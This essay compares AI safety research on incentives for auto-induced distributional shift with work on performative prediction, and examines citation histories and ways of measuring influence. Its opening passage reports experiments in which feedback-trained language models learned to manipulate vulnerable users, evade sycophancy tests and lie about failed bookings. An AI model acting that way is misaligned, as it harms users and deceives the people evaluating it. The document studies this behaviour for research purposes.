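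Some of this behaviour was ordinary sycophancy. In conversations resembling therapy, users already wanted support for a harmful plan, and the model learned to give it. Another setting comes closer to Krueger and colleagues' concern, because the model learned to change what users did in a way that improved its later feedback. These users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to do it. The simulation then gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

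When only 2 percent of users were open to such influence, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. Measuring performative power could also fail to reveal it, because the measure averages over all participants. If 2 percent of people each move by one unit and the rest don't move, the average movement is 0.02 units. An investigator would have to measure vulnerable groups separately, and might not know in advance who belongs to them.

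Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up up to three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. When the assistant could not complete bookings, this filter stopped it from lying that they had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

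Language models simulated all these users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the users would reward. Williams and colleagues argue only that such feedback is plausible for at least a small minority of real people. If they are right, the 2 percent result matters more than the experiments in which every user could be exploited.

Pan and colleagues' 2024 experiments concern feedback loops that arise after training, while a model is in use. An agent that works for weeks has more opportunity to create such loops than a chatbot that answers one question, but the field evidence above concerns chat assistants.

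### Measuring influence and pursuit together

Research on performative prediction has produced ways to measure a system's influence on real people and identified conditions under which a firm can estimate that influence from its records. These methods take the deployed system as given and don't explain why training produced it. AI safety experiments vary only the training, which can show whether a learner seeks influence, but they have used simulated people. None of these studies measures both how much a deployed system influences people and whether it seeks that influence.

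An ordinary trial of two assistants can't close this gap, even with millions of users. Suppose a company trains assistant A to raise users' ratings over the following month and assistant B, otherwise identical, to raise only the next rating. It randomly gives each user one of them for a month. Then it asks half of each group to rate A and the other half to rate B. The approval rates might be:

| | Approval of A | Approval of B |
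|---|---|---|
| Users who spent the month with A | 80% | 76% |
| Users who spent the month with B | 74% | 75% |

A's advantage in the usual trial, which compares only 80 with 75 percent, comes entirely from how A changed its own users. Users who spent the month with B slightly prefer B. The table therefore lets us distinguish this steering from learning. If A's users became easier to please and B's did not, and the same happened in several pairs of training runs, training on later ratings would be the likely cause, which would be evidence of pursuit.

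In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may well discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it also rewards answers that make users easier to satisfy, which is the incentive that Krueger and colleagues wanted to hide.

The experiment would be hard to run because a company would have to give some users an assistant it suspected of manipulating them, for long enough to change them. It would also have to follow up with people who stopped using either assistant, because if A drove away its critics, leaving them out would make A look better.

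## Who cited whom, and whether either line reinvented the other

Krueger and colleagues presented the idea of ADS at a workshop nine months before Perdomo and colleagues' "Performative Prediction" appeared, and posted their paper seven months after it. Neither group cited the other. Critics sometimes complain that AI safety research gives new names to things other fields already study, and ADS can look like an example if one compares only the dates of the papers.

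### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March or April 2018 | Work on ADS begins, by Krueger's account |
| 6 May 2019 | Workshop talk on hidden incentives for distributional shift |
| September 2019 | A new version of the ADS work calls the effect "self-induced" shift |
| 16 February 2020 | "Performative Prediction" appears on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers |
| September 2020 | The ADS paper appears on arXiv |
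| 26 February 2021 | Perdomo and colleagues post their last revision |

A later version of the ADS paper has the title *Revealing the Incentive to Cause Distributional Shift*.

The 2018 date rests on Krueger's memory, but the talk is on record. Krueger and colleagues, who then included Shane Legg, gave it in a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Their abstract already describes the main ideas, which are the effect of meta-learning, a test environment and a remedy. They mention a large body of research on shift caused by deploying a trained system, call their own goal "similar, but distinct", and do not present the shift itself as a discovery.

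Each group therefore had a chance to cite the other. Perdomo and colleagues could have found the workshop abstract before posting their first version, and the full ADS paper before posting their last. Krueger and colleagues had seven months to find the performative prediction paper, which also appeared that year at ICML, a large conference.

### Two reference lists with nothing in common

Krueger and colleagues list 64 works, and Perdomo and colleagues list 42 in their revised version. Neither list includes the other group's work, and no item appears in both.

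About a third of the references in the ADS paper concern fake news, filter bubbles and their effects on society. Much of the rest concerns meta-learning, bandit problems, dataset shift and the incentives of AI systems. Perdomo and colleagues draw instead on strategic classification, concept drift, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Kieran Healy, who wrote about theories that change what they describe.

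Krueger and colleagues write that they are "far from the first to study" the phenomenon. They cite a 2017 paper by Schulam and Saria, who wanted to keep medical predictions from becoming false when doctors acted on them, and so proposed predicting how a patient would fare under a specified treatment, such as less aggressive care. They also cite Goodfellow, who argued in 2019 that defences against attacks on a model are badly flawed if they are designed without considering how they change the attacks.

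The closest predecessor that Krueger and colleagues name is a 2018 paper by Shah, Blanchet and Johari on a bandit problem in which a platform's choices affect which users arrive later. Shah and colleagues wanted algorithms to exploit this effect, whereas Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent learners from exploiting it when nobody intended that. So the disagreement over whether steering is a goal or a failure was already present in research that Krueger and colleagues had read.

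Neither list includes the older work of Morgenstern, Merton, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. Krueger and colleagues illustrate self-fulfilling prophecies with someone who owns an asset and raises its value by publicly predicting that it will rise. They credit this to the 2017 work on oracles by Armstrong and O'Rourke, although Merton had written his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies almost seventy years earlier.

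Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later filled this gap for performative prediction in a survey that begins with Morgenstern. They describe the convergence theorem for retraining as an algorithmic analogue of the 1954 result on public forecasts.

The survey also excludes part of what Perdomo and colleagues credited in 2020. MacKenzie studied how financial markets change when people apply economic theory in them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner place this kind of performativity outside their framework because it comes from the use of a theory rather than any particular prediction.

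### Krueger's reply

A commenter on an online summary of the ADS paper said that it seemed closely related to performative prediction and that the relationship deserved discussion. Krueger replied that reviewers in the latest round had said the same. He agreed that the two were very close, but said that performative prediction researchers "seem to only slowly be approaching" the main point of the ADS work, the incentive to cause shift. He considered the research on causal influence diagrams much more closely related in that respect.

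By 2021, Izzo and colleagues had published an algorithm designed to lower a model's loss partly by changing its data. Krueger and colleagues instead asked whether ordinary training might do the same when nobody wanted it to.

Krueger and colleagues argued that designers should care how a learner achieves a good score. The field has since moved closer to that question. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that future research should examine how existing methods reach their stable or optimal models, for example by giving less weight to unreliable features.

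Kehrenberg and colleagues also advise pollsters against adjusting an election forecast to allow for how voters will react to it, even though this could make the forecast more accurate. They argue that an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free from any attempt to manipulate voters. Krueger and colleagues similarly consider it undesirable for a news recommender to become more accurate by changing its readers.

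### Later citations

Researchers have since begun to cite work from the other line, though seldom the paper that introduced ADS.

| Work | What it cites from the other line |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, September 2020 | Nothing |
| Perdomo and colleagues, revised February 2021 | Nothing |
| Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023 | Perdomo and colleagues' definitions of stability and optimality |
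| Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025 version | Pan and colleagues on feedback loops in language models, but not the ADS paper |
| Fybish and Susnjak, December 2025 | Hudson on scoring forecasters against each other |
| Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026 | Oesterheld and colleagues on honest forecasts |

The most surprising omission is in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, which appeared five years after the ADS paper but does not cite it. The survey lists more than a hundred works, and the ADS paper would have fitted easily among them, since they include a 2019 paper on feedback loops in recommender systems and two on training models on the output of earlier ones. The survey and the ADS paper also have no references in common.

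A citing paper can also leave out the cited paper's main concern. Oesterheld and colleagues were mainly worried that scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts, but Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they wanted a loss function for finding self-consistent forecasts with high scores.

### Whether either line reinvented the other

The strongest criticism of the ADS paper is that it neglected existing work, regardless of who came first in 2019 or 2020. Economists and sociologists had for decades studied predictions that change their own outcomes, and Krueger and colleagues cite none of them. They also cite nothing on strategic classification, although Hardt and three colleagues had published a paper with that title in 2016. By September 2020, a mathematical framework existed that could express both of their incentive tests in a few lines, but they defined the shift in words and gave it a new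 name. As a result, researchers now have two vocabularies for largely the same phenomenon, and someone who knows only one will miss work that uses the other.

The ADS researchers gave their talk before anyone had published the performative prediction framework, so they could not have copied or overlooked it then. That is a good defence against the charge that they reinvented it, but a weaker one for their 2020 paper, which should have cited Perdomo and colleagues. Still, failing to cite a recent paper is a smaller fault than presenting its results as new, and the ADS paper contains none of those results. It has no distribution map, no convergence theorem and no distinction between stable and optimal models.

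Krueger and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to consider hidden incentives for ADS and how meta-learning relates to them. This claim is about incentives, not the shift itself, and nothing in Perdomo and colleagues' framework contradicts it.

Perdomo and colleagues wrote in their abstract that performativity "has so far been neglected in supervised learning". Schulam and Saria's paper is a counterexample, since it deals with predictive models whose predictions doctors act on. The 2019 workshop paper is also one, at least in part, because it criticises learning algorithms for assuming that they have no influence on the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the narrower, more defensible claim that, until recently, the theoretical foundations of machine learning left no room for this kind of feedback.

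The stable points in "Performative Prediction" closely resemble the correct public forecasts of 1954, but the paper does not cite the economists who had proved that such forecasts exist. Anyone who counts the ADS paper as a reinvention because it omits older work should therefore probably say the same of "Performative Prediction". That would be harsh, because both papers found something new about the old phenomenon they rediscovered. "Performative Prediction" shows when retraining will reach a stable point, which the 1954 theorem does not. The ADS paper tests which learning algorithms discover an incentive by accident, which neither the economists nor Perdomo and colleagues did.

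### What each group missed

Krueger and colleagues could have used Perdomo and colleagues' notation to interpret their simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy, which does not show how much of a recommender's accuracy came from changing its readers. The decoupled performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that results from deploying another model, suggests also testing each trained recommender on the readers the site started with.

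Suppose two recommenders both predict 70 percent of their current readers' clicks, but on the original readers one predicts 64 percent and the other 52 percent. The change in readers accounts for 6 points of the first recommender's accuracy and 18 points of the second's. This would not prove that the second had sought the change, since it might just have become worse at predicting readers it no longer saw. But the comparison would have measured the gain more directly, and it is easy to make in a simulation, because researchers can restart the site with its original readers.

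Krueger and colleagues measured changes in readers' interests by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the old and new interests. For changes in the mix of readers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. These measures show that a shift took place, but not how much it could have affected the loss. The Wasserstein distance puts a limit on that effect if the loss cannot change too sharply with the data, so a small value would have ruled out a large gain from the shift.

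Krueger and colleagues also conjectured that population-based training (PBT) can exploit a change in users' interests only if the change is smooth enough. Perdomo and colleagues' notion of sensitivity would have been a natural starting point for making this conjecture precise, though Krueger and colleagues would have had to adapt it to a site where past recommendations continue to affect users.

Researchers in performative prediction could have learned from the ADS paper that a guarantee about retraining may not cover everything a company does with its models. Imagine a bank with twenty branches. Each branch retrains its own credit model every month, and the conditions of the convergence theorem hold at each one. Once a year, head office replaces the four least accurate models with copies of the four most accurate. A model can rank highly because it drove away applicants who were hard to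 predict, so the yearly replacement favours models that change who applies. The theorem correctly describes how each branch's retraining moves towards a stable model, but it doesn't cover this selection by head office.

The ADS paper also cites a 2007 paper by Sutton, Koop and Silver in which meta-learning improved performance by preventing the inner learner from converging. This result is relevant to performative prediction, which studies when retraining converges, because an outer loop that rewards performance may work against convergence.

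The simulated news site could also have been useful for research on performative prediction, where Kehrenberg and colleagues see a clear shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets. The site is not realistic, and Krueger and colleagues call it extremely crude, but it has been available since 2020 and would suit the stateful versions of performative prediction.

### Possible explanations

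Why the two groups missed each other is a matter of conjecture. Perdomo and colleagues may have missed the ADS work because of publication delay. The ADS paper appeared on arXiv sixteen months after the workshop talk, and "Performative Prediction" came out in between. Before the arXiv version, anyone looking for earlier work would have had to find an abstract from a specialised workshop. The changing name probably made the work harder to find, since the workshop title mentions "misleading meta-objectives" and the effect was first called "self-induced" and then "auto-induced".

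The ADS paper doesn't cite "Performative Prediction", even though it was easy to find by September 2020. The most recent entry in the ADS reference list is a paper on incentives from January 2020, one month before "Performative Prediction" appeared. Krueger and colleagues may have largely finished reviewing related work by then and posted their paper months later without searching again.

Vocabulary probably matters more for the later surveys. Fybish and Susnjak searched two databases for works that contained "performative" together with "prediction" or a similar word, and searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase "performative prediction". They found 724 results from 2019 to 2025. These searches would easily miss the ADS paper because "performative" does not appear in its title or abstract.

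The later citations fit this explanation. The surveys in the table cite three safety papers. Two of them, one by Oesterheld and colleagues and one by Hudson, have "performative" in their titles. The third, by Pan and colleagues, does not, but one of its authors, Meena Jagadeesan, also wrote "Performative Power" with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. The surveys' authors may have found these papers through a shared word or colleague more than through a shared subject. But they may have found them in other ways, and three papers are too few to establish a pattern.

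Once such a gap exists, the usual search methods tend to preserve it. Fybish and Susnjak also followed citations backwards and forwards from several key papers, and added two works that way. Following references backwards from "Performative Prediction" cannot lead directly to the ADS paper, and the two papers cite no common source that could connect them. A reader has to start from a later paper that cites both, or already know both names.
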